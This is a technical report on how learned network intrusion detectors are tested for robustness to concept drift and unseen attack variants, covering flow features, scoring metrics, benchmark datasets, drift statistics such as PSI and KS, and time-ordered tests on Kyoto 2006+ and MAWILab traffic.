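# Network intrusion detection under concept drift and unseen attack variants: how robustness is tested and where detectors fail

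## How learned intrusion detectors work and how they are scored

A network intrusion detection system monitors traffic and raises an alarm at signs of attack. The oldest systems use signatures, which are hand-written rules that each match the pattern of a known attack. Signatures take work to write and maintain, and they are of little use against attacks that nobody has described yet, so researchers have turned to models that learn from recorded traffic. Operators have been slow to adopt these models. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025), a survey of 89 public datasets, reports that only a fraction of monitoring teams relied on machine learning in the early 2020s.

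In published tests, learned detectors routinely score near 100% when the training and test traffic come from the same recording. They score far lower on later traffic, new attacks or a different network. Researchers often call the change in traffic over time concept drift. Much of the work on robustness consists of building tests that isolate one of these changes at a time.

### From packets to an alarm

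When someone visits a web page, their computer and the server exchange perhaps a dozen packets to open the connection, request and send the page, and close the connection. A program then condenses these packets into one flow, a summary record of the conversation. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS* page describes how CICFlowMeter, a widely used program, does this. The first packet sets the forward direction, so packets from the visitor's computer count as forward and the server's replies count as backward. Under TCP, which opens and closes connections explicitly, a flow normally ends with a packet carrying the closing flag (FIN). UDP has no closing packet, so a UDP flow ends after a timeout, for instance 600 seconds.

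CICFlowMeter computes more than 80 features from the packets of each flow, including duration, packet and byte counts in each direction, the spread of packet sizes and the gaps between packets. These features leave out the content of the messages, but this matters less than it once did because encryption now hides much of that content anyway. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues, 2026) gives encryption as one reason for the shift to flows.

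One record in the NSL-KDD dataset, reproduced by the German research group FKIE-CAD, begins with the values 0, tcp, http, SF, 281 and 1951. These describe a web connection that lasted under a second, opened and closed properly, sent 281 bytes and received 1,951. A later value, 30, is the number of connections to the same server in the preceding two seconds. The record has 41 such features, followed by the label "normal".

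A model needs numbers on comparable scales. Preprocessing usually turns a category such as "tcp" into columns of zeros and ones, and rescales each numerical feature by x′ = (x − min) / (max − min), with the minimum and maximum taken from the training data. If training connections sent between 0 and 10,000 bytes, 281 bytes becomes 0.0281. A later connection that sends 50,000 bytes is scaled to 5, far outside the training range of 0 to 1.

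The resulting list of numbers is called the feature vector, and the model turns it into a score. A random forest, for example, is a collection of decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no tests on features. If 7 out of 100 trees end in "attack", the score is roughly 0.07. The detector raises an alarm only if the score is above a threshold, which is chosen separately from the model. Changing the threshold changes how many attacks the detector catches and how many false alarms it raises. The threshold setting in use is called the operating point.

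Most published detectors assess each flow separately. El Mahdaouy and colleagues regard this as a basic weakness because the evidence of a real attack campaign can be spread across many flows and several days.

### Two kinds of learned detector

A supervised detector trains on flows labelled benign or attack and learns to tell them apart. An anomaly detector trains on normal traffic, without attack labels, and flags flows that differ from it. In *AnoShift*, Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues (2022) built an anomaly detector from a small language model. During training, they hid 15% of a flow's features at a time, and the model learned to predict them from the rest. At test time, they hid features in the same way ten times per flow and scored the flow by how little probability the model gave to the true values. A flow with an unusual combination of features gets a high score because its hidden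 values are hard to predict.

Labeled training data helps a great deal when the test traffic resembles it. On traffic from the same years as the training set, the best supervised model tested by Dragoi and colleagues ranked an attack flow above a benign one 99.8% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the best anomaly detector. Anomaly detectors are appealing because, in principle, they can flag an attack without having seen an example of it. But they can also flag harmless new traffic, such as traffic from a new application.

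Researchers use the term "anomaly detection" loosely. In *MAWIFlow Benchmark*, Schraven, Windmann and Niggemann (2025) present a benchmark for anomaly detection, but all five of their baseline models are supervised. In this report, "anomaly detector" always means a model of normal traffic.

### Families, sub-classes and sub-variants

Whether an attack counts as new depends on how finely one divides attacks. An attack family is a broad group of attacks that share an aim or method. Denial of service, for example, is a family of attacks meant to make a machine unusable for legitimate users.

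Datasets divide the denial-of-service family into labeled sub-classes. One of them, Slowloris, opens ordinary connections to a web server and keeps them open with requests that never finish, until the server has no connections left for anyone else. In flow records, this appears as long conversations with few packets and long gaps. Hulk sends a high volume of requests in rapid succession, so its features are almost the opposite of Slowloris's. SlowHTTPTest, a third sub-class, resembles Slowloris much more closely, although under the labels all three are equally different from one another.

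A sub-variant is a form of a known attack that differs in tool, settings or target. If Slowloris sends its partial requests half as often, the average gap between packets doubles and the packet rate halves, but the attack's aim and label stay the same. The large staged datasets contain few sub-variants of each attack. For example, the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)* page lists a single Slowloris session, run from 9:47 to 10:10 on a Wednesday morning from one machine against one web server.

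### The scores

Suppose a detector handles 1,000 flows, of which 100 belong to attacks, with this result:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attack flows | 80 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN) |
| Benign flows | 45 false positives (FP) | 855 true negatives (TN) |

All but one of the common scores follow from these four counts.

| Score | Computation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all flows = 935 / 1,000 | 0.935 |
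| Detection rate (recall) | TP / (TP + FN) = 80 / 100 | 0.80 |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) = 45 / 900 | 0.05 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) = 80 / 125 | 0.64 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 160 / 225 | 0.71 |
| Macro-F1 | mean of F1 for attacks (0.71) and for benign flows (0.96) | 0.84 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) | (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)] = 67,500 / 99,216 | 0.68 |

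Accuracy is the least informative of these metrics, because a detector that never raised an alarm would reach 0.90 on these flows. Precision is the share of alarms that are real. It falls as attacks become rarer, unlike the detection rate and the false-positive rate. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, so it is high only when both are high.

Macro-F1 computes F1 for every class and averages them with equal weight. With two classes, as here, the easy benign class raises the score. With a dozen attack classes, the averaging can lower it instead, because a class with twenty flows counts as much as one with two hundred thousand. MCC uses all four cells of the confusion matrix. It runs from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (no better than chance) to 1, and the silent detector scores 0.

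The remaining metric, AUROC, is calculated from the scores the detector assigns to flows. It is the probability that a random attack flow scores higher than a random benign one, and a detector that guesses at random would get about 0.5. If three attack flows score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four benign flows score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, there are twelve pairs of one attack and one benign flow. The attack flow scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.7, so AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

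AUROC does not depend on any threshold, which makes it useful for comparing models, but it can also mislead. With the threshold at 0.5, this detector catches two of the three attacks, and at 0.35 it catches all three, with one false alarm in both cases. An operator has to choose one threshold, and a model with an excellent AUROC can still perform badly at that threshold.

### The datasets

Most of the tests use one or more of six datasets. For the staged datasets, researchers ran the attacks themselves on a test network, usually alongside simulated users.

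| Dataset | Period of traffic | Staged or real | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 1998 | Staged | The simulation that produced the attacks |
| Kyoto 2006+ | November 2006 to December 2015 | Real | Decoy machines, security software and connection history; benign traffic from one server |
| MAWILab | 2007 to 2024 | Real | Agreement among four anomaly detectors |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 3–7 July 2017 | Staged | Attack timetable, addresses and ports |
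| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Attacks from 14 February to 2 March 2018 | Staged | Attack timetable, addresses and ports |
| CIC-DDoS2019 | Two days in 2018, order uncertain | Staged | Time, addresses and ports |

NSL-KDD is a cleaned version of KDD'99, which came from a simulation sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA. Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues (2009), in *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set*, created it by removing duplicates, which made up 78% of the original training records, and keeping fewer of the easiest cases. KDD'99 has 24 attack types in its training data and 14 more that occur only in the test data, so it has always included a small test of how detectors handle unseen attacks.

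Staging attacks makes traffic easy to label, because the experimenters know when each attack ran and from which address. It also avoids the privacy problems of publishing real traffic. But staged traffic is narrow and artificial. The benign traffic in CIC-IDS2017, for example, comes from simulations of 25 users.

The two real datasets have the opposite problem, since nobody knows for certain what the traffic was. Kyoto 2006+ comes from 348 honeypots, decoy machines with no legitimate visitors, so its makers could treat nearly everything that arrived as hostile. They also ran security software over the traffic. *ASNM Datasets* (2019) reports that more than 425,000 of the attack sessions triggered no intrusion alert but contained shellcode, a piece of code that an intruder tries to run on the victim's machine. The benign traffic comes from a single mail and domain-name server, and Dragoi and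 colleagues acknowledge that this makes it narrow. Attacks make up 89.5% of the data, whereas most traffic on an ordinary network is benign.

The MAWILab dataset labels fifteen-minute daily traffic recordings from a link between Japan and the United States. *MAWILab* (Fontugne, Borgnat and colleagues, 2010) combined four unsupervised detectors, each with three settings, to produce the labels. The method groups alarms that cover the same flows, then accepts or rejects each group. Traffic that no alarm covers counts as benign. A model's score on MAWILab therefore measures agreement with four older detectors, and detecting an attack they had all missed would count as a false positive. The MAWI Working Group, which maintains the traffic archive, reports that the labelling ended in December 2024.

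CIC-DDoS2019 has a training day with twelve attack types and a test day with seven. IEEE DataPort's *DDoS Attack Dataset* page dates the training day to 12 January 2018 and the test day to 11 March 2018, but the timetable on the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *DDoS evaluation dataset (CIC-DDoS2019)* page lists the day with seven attacks first. Someone may have swapped the day and month in these dates. If the correct dates are 1 December and 3 November, which would fit the timetable, the standard split trains on the later day and tests on the earlier one.

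### Similarity, novelty and the random split

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) that machine learning is much better at finding activity similar to what it has seen before than at finding new activity. A spam filter works because it trains on plenty of both spam and ordinary mail. An anomaly detector trains only on normal traffic and must treat everything unlike it as suspect. This is safe only if the training traffic covers the whole range of normal behaviour, which it never does on real networks. Sommer and Paxson thought machine learning was more promising for detecting variations of known attacks, with examples of those attacks in the training data.

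Training on known attacks might be enough to detect most new ones. Tavallaee and colleagues mention that some intrusion experts believe most novel attacks are variants of known ones. But this argument doesn't specify how similar a variant must be for a detector to catch it. A detector trained on Slowloris may also catch the attack at half the rate, three years later, or on another company's network, but each case needs to be measured.

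The most common test is a random split, which divides one dataset into training and test flows by chance. It does not measure robustness to drift or unseen attack variants, and almost any competent model scores very well on it when the data is staged. Tavallaee and colleagues trained 21 simple classifiers on random samples of 50,000 records from the KDD'99 training data. All 21 correctly classified the same 98% of records in the whole training set and the same 87% in the separate test set, which has extra attack types. Sixteen years later, Schraven and colleagues split CIC-IDS2017 80/20, apparently at random, and three tree-based models reached accuracies of 0.9986 to 0.9990. The random forest had an AUROC of 0.9999. With the same procedure on real MAWILab traffic, its AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.91 in each of three sample years. Some of that gap must come from MAWILab's uncertain labels,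 so the gap alone does not show how much harder real traffic is.

Scores this close to 100% are not enough to determine which model is better. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, compares careful studies that contradict one another. In one, a random forest scores 99.9%, above convolutional and recurrent networks at 98%. In another, recurrent networks rank first, and in a third, plain feed-forward networks do. Le attributes these contradictions to differences in evaluation design that are more than large enough to produce such margins.

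The Slowloris session in CIC-IDS2017 shows why detectors score highly, regardless of any errors in the data. The session lasted 23 minutes and involved one tool, one attacker and one victim. An 80/20 random split puts about four fifths of its flows into the training set and the rest, which are near copies, into the test set. The benign flows come from the same simulated users in the same week. A model can therefore classify every test flow correctly by recognising that particular session, and its score doesn't measure whether it could recognise another. A deployed detector encounters only other sessions, and Goldschmidt and Chudá warn that even an attack repeated with identical settings will probably produce different traffic on a different network.

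## What concept drift is and how it is measured

A detector trained on one recording can fail on another for several unrelated reasons, and probability notation helps to separate them. Let x be the feature vector of a flow and y its correct label, such as benign, Slowloris or port scan. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability that a random flow has those features and that label. It factors in two ways:

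P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

P(x) describes how often flows with features x occur, whatever their label, and P(y|x) is the chance that such a flow has label y. A supervised detector estimates P(y|x). In the second factorisation, P(y) is the share of flows in class y, and P(x|y) describes the features of flows in that class. An anomaly detector in effect estimates P(x|y) for the benign class alone.

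### Four kinds of change

Between an earlier and a later period, traffic can change in four ways:

- Covariate shift: P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same.
- Prior shift: P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same.
- Concept drift in the strict sense: P(y|x) changes, so flows with the same features now have a different label, or a different chance of it.
- Arrival of a new class: P(y) for some label rises from zero.

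The first two definitions follow *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020), and the last follows *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015).

Prior shift, strict concept drift and covariate shift can overlap. Suppose that half of all attack flows, and 1% of benign flows, consist of a single small packet. If attacks make up 1% of traffic, Bayes' rule gives a 34% chance that a single-packet flow is an attack. If attacks rise to 10% of traffic, the chance rises to 85%, although the features within each class have not changed. This prior shift has changed P(y|x), so it also meets the definition of strict concept drift. If no attack flow shared its features with a benign one, P(y|x) would always be 0 or 1, and the same rise in attacks would count as covariate shift instead of strict concept drift.

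The names for these changes are less standardized than the formulas. Webb and colleagues mention that authors often call a change in P(y|x) "prior probability shift", a term that elsewhere means a change in P(y). *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) calls a change in P(y|x) real drift and a change in P(x) virtual drift. The review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) reports that more and more publications use "concept drift" for any change in P(x, y), and it uses the term the same way.

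Many intrusion papers do the same. *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* (2026) explicitly applies the term "concept drift" to covariate shift, prior shift and unseen attack classes. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (Zha, Kang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as any change in P(x, y).

Using "concept drift" broadly obscures what an operator would have to do about a drop in performance. After a prior shift, moving the alarm threshold may be enough. New benign software requires new examples of benign traffic, and a new attack class requires examples of the attack. After strict concept drift, some of the old training labels are wrong and someone has to correct them. These situations can be hard to tell apart, even when a paper tries to. *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* attributes a model's failure on a second dataset to covariate drift in its text, but its table of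 drift types lists the same failure as a changed relationship between features and labels. Either could explain the low score, because a model can fail on unfamiliar flows even if their correct labels never changed.

### Hard cases

Suppose a browser update makes ordinary web flows use larger packets. This causes covariate shift because the distribution of packet sizes changes. It also causes strict concept drift if only a data-theft tool used to produce packets of those sizes, because a flow with such packets is now less likely to be an attack. The definition of an attack and the labels of individual flows stay the same, but the features are worse at separating the two classes.

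A week with ten times more scanning is a prior shift if "scan" is its own label, because each scan looks the same as before. With only two labels, benign and attack, the same increase changes P(x|attack), so it no longer fits the definition of prior shift. For example, if 10 of every 100 attack flows used to be scans, there are now 100 scans alongside the 90 other attack flows, and scans have gone from 10% to 53% of the attack class.

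When the security team approves a scanner that it previously treated as hostile, the scanner's flows stay the same but their label changes. P(y|x) changes while P(x) stays the same, which Webb and colleagues call pure class drift. The share of attacks also falls, but this is not prior shift, because removing the scanner's flows changes what the attack class looks like. The change may also be partial. If 300 of the 500 weekly flows with this pattern come from the approved scanner and the rest from intruders, P(attack|x) drops from 1 to 0.4, and no detector can separate the two groups correctly from those features alone.

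A new flooding tool is the hardest change to classify. Zha and colleagues give the emergence of a novel attack as their example of a change in P(y|x). This is accurate if the tool's flows resemble traffic that used to be benign, such as busy downloads. If they resemble those of Hulk, the older flooding tool, P(y|x) hardly changes and the tool just adds more traffic of a known kind. If they resemble nothing seen before, P(y|x) had no earlier value at those features, so it cannot have changed. The tool adds a new class only if the dataset labels each flooding tool separately.

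### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

Any of these changes can happen at different speeds. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines a drift's width as the time between its start and its end. A sudden drift has a width near zero, as when a botnet begins an attack. In a gradual drift, old and new traffic coexist while the new becomes more common, as when users install a browser update over several weeks. Some authors use "incremental" only for a third pattern, in which the traffic itself changes smoothly, as when web pages slowly grow larger.

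Whether drift is sudden or gradual depends on the timescale. Webb and colleagues call drift sudden if it finishes within a maximum duration, which the researcher chooses for the application. Drift caused by a two-week browser rollout would be sudden in a ten-year archive and gradual in hourly measurements.

In recurring drift, traffic returns to an earlier state, as when office traffic resumes every morning and backups start every evening. A detector retrained only on recent daytime traffic may raise false alarms when the backups start. Monitors can also miss recurring drift. Hinder and colleagues describe a period in which traffic goes from state A to state B and back to A. If a monitor splits this period in the middle of B and compares the two halves, both contain the same mixture of A and B, so the monitor detects no difference.

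### Measuring how far the features have moved

To measure a shift in one feature, the simplest approach is to sort its values into bins and compare the share of flows in each. The population stability index (PSI), which comes from credit scoring, does this with

PSI = Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of reference flows in bin i and qᵢ is the share of new flows. Suppose half of the reference flows last less than a second and half last longer, and in the new traffic 80% are short. The bins go from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2). The first bin contributes (0.5 − 0.8) × ln(0.5/0.8) = 0.141 and the second contributes (0.5 − 0.2) × ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.275, so PSI is about 0.42. By custom, analysts regard values below 0.10 as little change and values of 0.25 or more as severe.

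Jeffreys divergence is built from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ), which gives a different answer if P and Q trade places. Adding the two directions removes the asymmetry:

J(P, Q) = KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P)

In the example, the Jeffreys divergence is 0.223 + 0.193, or about 0.42, which matches the PSI. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) shows that the two are equal for any set of bins.

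The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic needs no bins. Let F(v) be the share of flows whose feature value is at most v. The statistic is the largest gap between the reference and new versions of this curve:

D = maxᵥ |F_ref(v) − F_new(v)|

In the example, the curves are at 0.5 and 0.8 at one second, so D is at least 0.3. D always lies between 0 and 1, whereas PSI has no upper limit. PSI is also very sensitive to empty bins, because the logarithm becomes infinite when a share is zero. *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* uses ten bins with equal shares of the reference data and adds 0.000001 to any empty bin. A single empty bin then contributes about 1.15 to PSI, more than four times the threshold for severe drift. Adding 0.001 instead would reduce that contribution to about 0.46.

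The same paper compares 45 features between CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and CIC-DDoS2019. PSI is at least 0.25 for 36 of them, and the largest KS statistic is 0.79. The two statistics rank the features differently. Of the seven top-ranked features, the shortest gap between forward packets has the highest PSI, at 6.35, but the lowest KS statistic, at 0.747. Some of this shift reflects a different mix of classes, since among benign and distributed denial-of-service flows, the benign share falls from about 38% to 3%. But a change in the mix of these two classes alone could not produce a KS statistic above 0.35, the difference between the two shares. If the comparison covered only these two classes, the traffic within at least one of them must have changed too.

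Neither statistic measures how far the values moved. If every flow's packets change from exactly 100 bytes to exactly 110, the KS statistic is 1, and it would also be 1 if they changed to 1,400. Optimal transport distinguishes these cases. It treats the two samples as piles of earth and finds the way to reshape one into the other with the least total movement, measured as the amount moved times the distance. The average move is 10 bytes in the first case and 1,300 in the second.

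Optimal-transport dataset distance extends this to whole labelled datasets. The method treats each flow as a point in feature space and matches flows from one dataset with flows from the other. The distance between two matched flows is the distance between their features plus a distance between their labels. The label distance is itself a transport distance between all the flows with one label and all the flows with the other. Two datasets can therefore be compared even if the same attack is labelled "Hulk" in one and "HTTP flood" in the other. Dragoi and colleagues used the method to compare years of Kyoto 2006+. The result depends on how the analyst scales the features, because there is no natural way to convert between bytes and seconds.

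### When a number is large enough to matter

PSI thresholds vary between fields. The usual upper threshold is 0.25, but *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the threshold for significant change at 0.2, and *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* sets it at 0.10. None of these thresholds accounts for sample size. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) compares them with a statistical test that multiplies PSI by nm/(n + m), where n and m are the two sample sizes, and checks the result against a chi-square distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are bins. For ten bins and a 5% false-alarm rate, the critical value is 16.9. With 100 flows in each sample, PSI must exceed 0.34 to be significant, so a "severe" PSI of 0.25 could be noise. With 100,000 flows in each, a PSI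 of 0.0004 is significant.

A statistically significant shift is weak evidence that detection has changed. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every KS test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice. The chi-square test also assumes independent observations, and flows from a single attack session are nearly identical, so the test will tend to give significant results too easily on network traffic.

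The harm a shift does depends on where it falls relative to the detector's decision boundary. Suppose a detector raises an alarm when the average gap between packets exceeds ten seconds, 1% of flows are slow attacks above this limit, and all benign flows are below it. A browser update could double the size of every benign packet and raise PSI for packet size far above 0.25 without causing any errors. If attackers instead shortened their gaps so that 90% of attack flows fell just below ten seconds, the detection rate would drop from 100% to 10%. The share of all flows above the limit would fall from 1% to 0.1%, so PSI for the average gap, with one bin on each side of the limit, would be 0.02, which counts as little change by the usual thresholds.

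Standard theory guarantees that a model's error after drift is at most its error before, plus the largest change in error that the drift could cause in any model of the same type. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) explains that this largest change can be big even when the drift leaves the decision boundary untouched, so the guarantee describes a worst case that is unlikely in practice.

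Covariate shift can raise a detector's false-positive rate without changing any correct label, although *Continual Learning with Strategic Selection and Forgetting for Network Intrusion Detection* (2024) sets it aside on the grounds that it "does not affect model performance". Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of web flows and 20% of video calls. If calls grow from 10% to 50% of benign traffic, the false-positive rate rises from 2.9% to 10.5%.

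### Changes that the statistics cannot detect

PSI and the KS statistic examine one feature at a time, so they miss drift that changes only the relationship between features. Suppose half of all flows are short with few packets and half are long with many packets. Later, half are short with many packets and half are long with few. Every flow is now of a new kind, but the distribution of each feature is unchanged, so both statistics are zero for both features. Hinder and colleagues tested this on artificial data by reversing the correlation between two features. Over 500 runs, a per-feature KS test distinguished periods with drift from periods without it barely better than chance.

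Testing many features separately also produces false alarms. With 80 independent features, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 98%. Testing each feature at a stricter level fixes this but makes real changes harder to find.

One alternative is to train a classifier to tell old flows from new ones using all the features together. If its AUROC on held-out flows is clearly above 0.5, the traffic has changed. This only works if the classifier can represent the change. In the same experiments, logistic regression, which has a straight decision boundary, performed at about chance level when only the correlation had changed, and a nearest-neighbour classifier did much better.

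A method that examines only features cannot detect a change that affects only P(y|x). The approved scanner sends the same flows as before, so anything computed from those flows stays the same. Solozobov confirmed this on 1.37 million loans by changing the labels but not the features. The readings of four monitors, which tracked the features, the model's scores and its confidence, did not change at all in any period. They had to stay the same because none of the monitors used labels, and the same limit applies to the label-free monitors that intrusion researchers propose. Zha and colleagues argue for such monitors because labelling network traffic by hand is too expensive. Their monitor looks for outliers in the detector's internal representation of each flow, and this representation would be identical before and after the team approved the scanner.

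Label-free monitoring therefore relies on the assumption, stated explicitly in *Time to Retrain?* (2024), that P(x) and P(y|x) often change at the same time. A new attack tool will usually change both, but a new security policy may not. Even when P(x) does change, the monitor cannot determine whether P(y|x) changed too, and *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) warns that analysts then waste effort labelling data to check harmless changes. Retraining after every alarm takes even more labelling. To find out whether P(y|x) has changed, someone has to label at least a sample of the recent flows.

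## Testing detectors on later years of traffic

The most direct way to measure decay is to train a detector on old traffic and score it on labelled traffic from later years. The staged datasets cover only days or weeks, so researchers have mostly used the two long recordings of real traffic, Kyoto 2006+ and MAWILab. Detectors lose much of their performance on both, but the size of the loss depends on the test setup and the source of the labels.

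### The rules of a time test

The usual rules for these tests come from research on malicious phone apps. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) evaluated two published classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, under several test designs, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious.

| Test design | DREBIN, F1 | MaMaDroid, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 |
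| Train on later apps, test on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malicious and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Cross-validation cuts the data into ten random parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine, so it is a random split done ten times. Only the last row resembles what a user of the classifier would experience. Pendlebury and colleagues drew three rules from these results:

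- Every training example must be older than every test example.
- Within each test period, the malicious and harmless examples must come from the same dates.
- The share of malicious examples in the test must match the share in real use.

The second rule is easy to break by accident when combining two data sources. If the benign flows come from 2012 and the attacks from 2016, a model can score well by learning to tell the two years apart, for example from a protocol version that did not exist in 2012.

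Breaking the third rule can hide decay completely. With the correct time order but 90% malicious apps in both the training and test sets, F1 was 0.94 for DREBIN and 0.96 for MaMaDroid, about the same as the 0.95 a classifier would score by flagging every app.

The first rule also applies to every step before and around training. Researchers most often break it when scaling data. In the earlier example, a scaler fitted to the training data alone turned a later flow of 50,000 bytes into 5. A scaler fitted to all the data would turn it into 1 and squeeze the training flows into the range from 0 to 0.2. The model would then be trained on data scaled by a maximum that nobody could have known at the time. El Mahdaouy and colleagues list normalization across training and test sets among the flaws that inflate published scores.

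Tuning should also be done without the test labels. Pendlebury and colleagues set aside the latest part of the training period, choose settings on that part, and treat the test labels as unknown throughout. In *Generating Kyoto 2016 Dataset for NIDS evaluation*, Tada, Kobayashi and colleagues (2017) trained each model on two months of Kyoto traffic and tested it on the next two, but they used the settings with the best average detection rate over all the test periods. An operator could not have made that choice in advance, so their scores are somewhat optimistic.

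Seasonal changes in traffic can also distort a test on later data. *CESNET-TimeSeries26* (2026), a dataset of traffic volumes over several years, includes a university whose daily traffic falls to between a tenth and a sixth of its usual level during vacations. A detector trained on that university's term-time traffic and tested on its August traffic would face a large shift even if the two recordings were only weeks apart. Comparing the same months in different years avoids this.

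### One number for a whole decay curve

A time test gives one score per test period, and Pendlebury and colleagues condense these into a single number, the area under time:

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σₖ [f(xₖ) + f(xₖ₊₁)] / 2, for k from 1 to N − 1

Here f(xₖ) is the score, such as F1, in the k-th test period, and N is the number of periods. The result is a weighted average of the scores in which the first and last periods count half as much as the others. A classifier with a perfect score in every period gets 1.

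The area under the F1 curve over 24 monthly periods was 0.58 for DREBIN, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a neural network that used the same features as DREBIN. DREBIN scored higher than the neural network in the first few months, so the better choice depends on how long the classifier must run without an update. Pendlebury and colleagues compute each month's score using only that month's apps, because a running total would smooth out a bad month.

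### AnoShift: five years of training, five years of tests

Dragoi and colleagues extended this kind of test to anomaly detectors in 2022. Their benchmark, AnoShift, uses Kyoto traffic from 2006 to 2010 for training and has three test sets. One contains held-out flows from the same years, so it works like a random split. NEAR covers 2011 to 2013, and FAR covers 2014 and 2015. They found most intrusion datasets too short or artificial for this purpose. They also examined several collections of system logs, which cover longer periods, but found no clear shift in them.

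They tested eleven anomaly detectors, and the table gives the AUROC of six.

| Detector | 2006–2010 | NEAR, 2011–2013 | FAR, 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepSVDD | 0.927 | 0.870 | 0.345 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.350 |
| Isolation Forest | 0.861 | 0.753 | 0.272 |
| COPOD | 0.856 | 0.542 | 0.504 |
| Small language model | 0.845 | 0.861 | 0.282 |
| Autoencoder | 0.810 | 0.441 | 0.200 |

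These detectors model normal traffic differently. DeepSVDD is a neural network that maps normal flows close to a central point and scores each flow by its distance from that point. Isolation Forest splits the data at random and gives high scores to flows that are isolated after few splits. An autoencoder compresses each flow and scores it by how badly it reconstructs the original. DeepSVDD and Isolation Forest kept most of their performance for up to three years, while the autoencoder was already below chance. On the 2014–2015 traffic, the best score was COPOD's 0.504, which is about chance level.

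Most of the FAR scores are well below 0.5, the score of random guessing, so a loss of useful information alone cannot explain them. A detector that scores 0.2 ranks benign flows above attacks four times out of five.

For example, suppose the training traffic consists largely of DNS lookups, the short queries that turn a website's name into an address. The detector scores a DNS lookup 0.1, a flow from an unfamiliar web service 0.5, and a scan 0.9. Years later, all the benign flows come from that web service, while 70% of the attack flows look like DNS lookups and 30% are scans. An attack flow outranks a benign flow only if it is a scan, so AUROC is 0.30. Reversing the scores would raise it to 0.70, but the operator would need labelled recent traffic to discover that the ranking had flipped.

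The Kyoto data show the same pattern. Dragoi and colleagues measured distances between years with optimal transport and found that the attacks of 2014 and 2015 were close to the normal traffic of the training years, while later normal traffic had moved away from it. One likely cause they name is a jump in the share of DNS traffic from 4% in 2013 to 37% in 2014. The normal class in this dataset comes from a mail and DNS server, so a detector trained on it will treat DNS lookups as normal. Tada and colleagues found alerts in the later data for DNS amplification, in which an attacker uses DNS servers to flood a third party with replies. Such attacks would fit the pattern, but neither paper establishes how much of the jump came from them.

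The three test sets do not establish a rate of decay. A month-by-month plot for the small language model shows performance on normal traffic declining slowly for years and then dropping suddenly just before 2014. The FAR result therefore reflects one large change in one network. AnoShift also has only one training period, so it cannot show how much of the failure comes from the model's age and how much from the peculiarities of 2014 and 2015; a model trained in 2013 might have failed just as badly a few months later.

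Twelve two-month tests by Tada and colleagues, covering November 2006 to December 2008, support this reading. Each used equal numbers of attacks and normal sessions. A random forest's false-positive rate was between 1% and 6.2% in ten tests and 13.6% in another. But when trained on March and April 2008 and tested on May and June, it wrongly flagged 36% of normal sessions. The three other supervised models also had their highest false-positive rates in that test. In the next test, after training on May and June, the random forest's rate fell back to 1.5%. All these months fall within AnoShift's training period, where the random split hides such episodes.

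Later researchers have mainly used AnoShift for testing, and direct criticism of it is hard to find. *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) used its data to test ways of updating detectors. It found that the Kyoto data for 2007 and 2011 published with the code for OWAD, an earlier updating method, had a different number of features from AnoShift's version. Scores that different papers report "on Kyoto" may therefore not be comparable.

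### MAWIFlow: eighteen years on a backbone link

Schraven and colleagues built MAWIFlow from the MAWILab recordings of the link between Japan and the United States. Each MAWILab label is a filter that lists the addresses, ports and time window of suspicious traffic. The MAWIFlow program copies the packets that match a filter into separate files and treats the remaining packets as benign. It then runs CICFlowMeter on each file and gives every flow the label of its file.

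An earlier conversion by other researchers ignored the time windows, so it could label a harmless conversation as an attack if it used the same addresses and ports as an attack at another time of day. Splitting the packets by time window first avoids this error, but it would also split any conversation that continued past the end of a window into two shorter flows with different labels.

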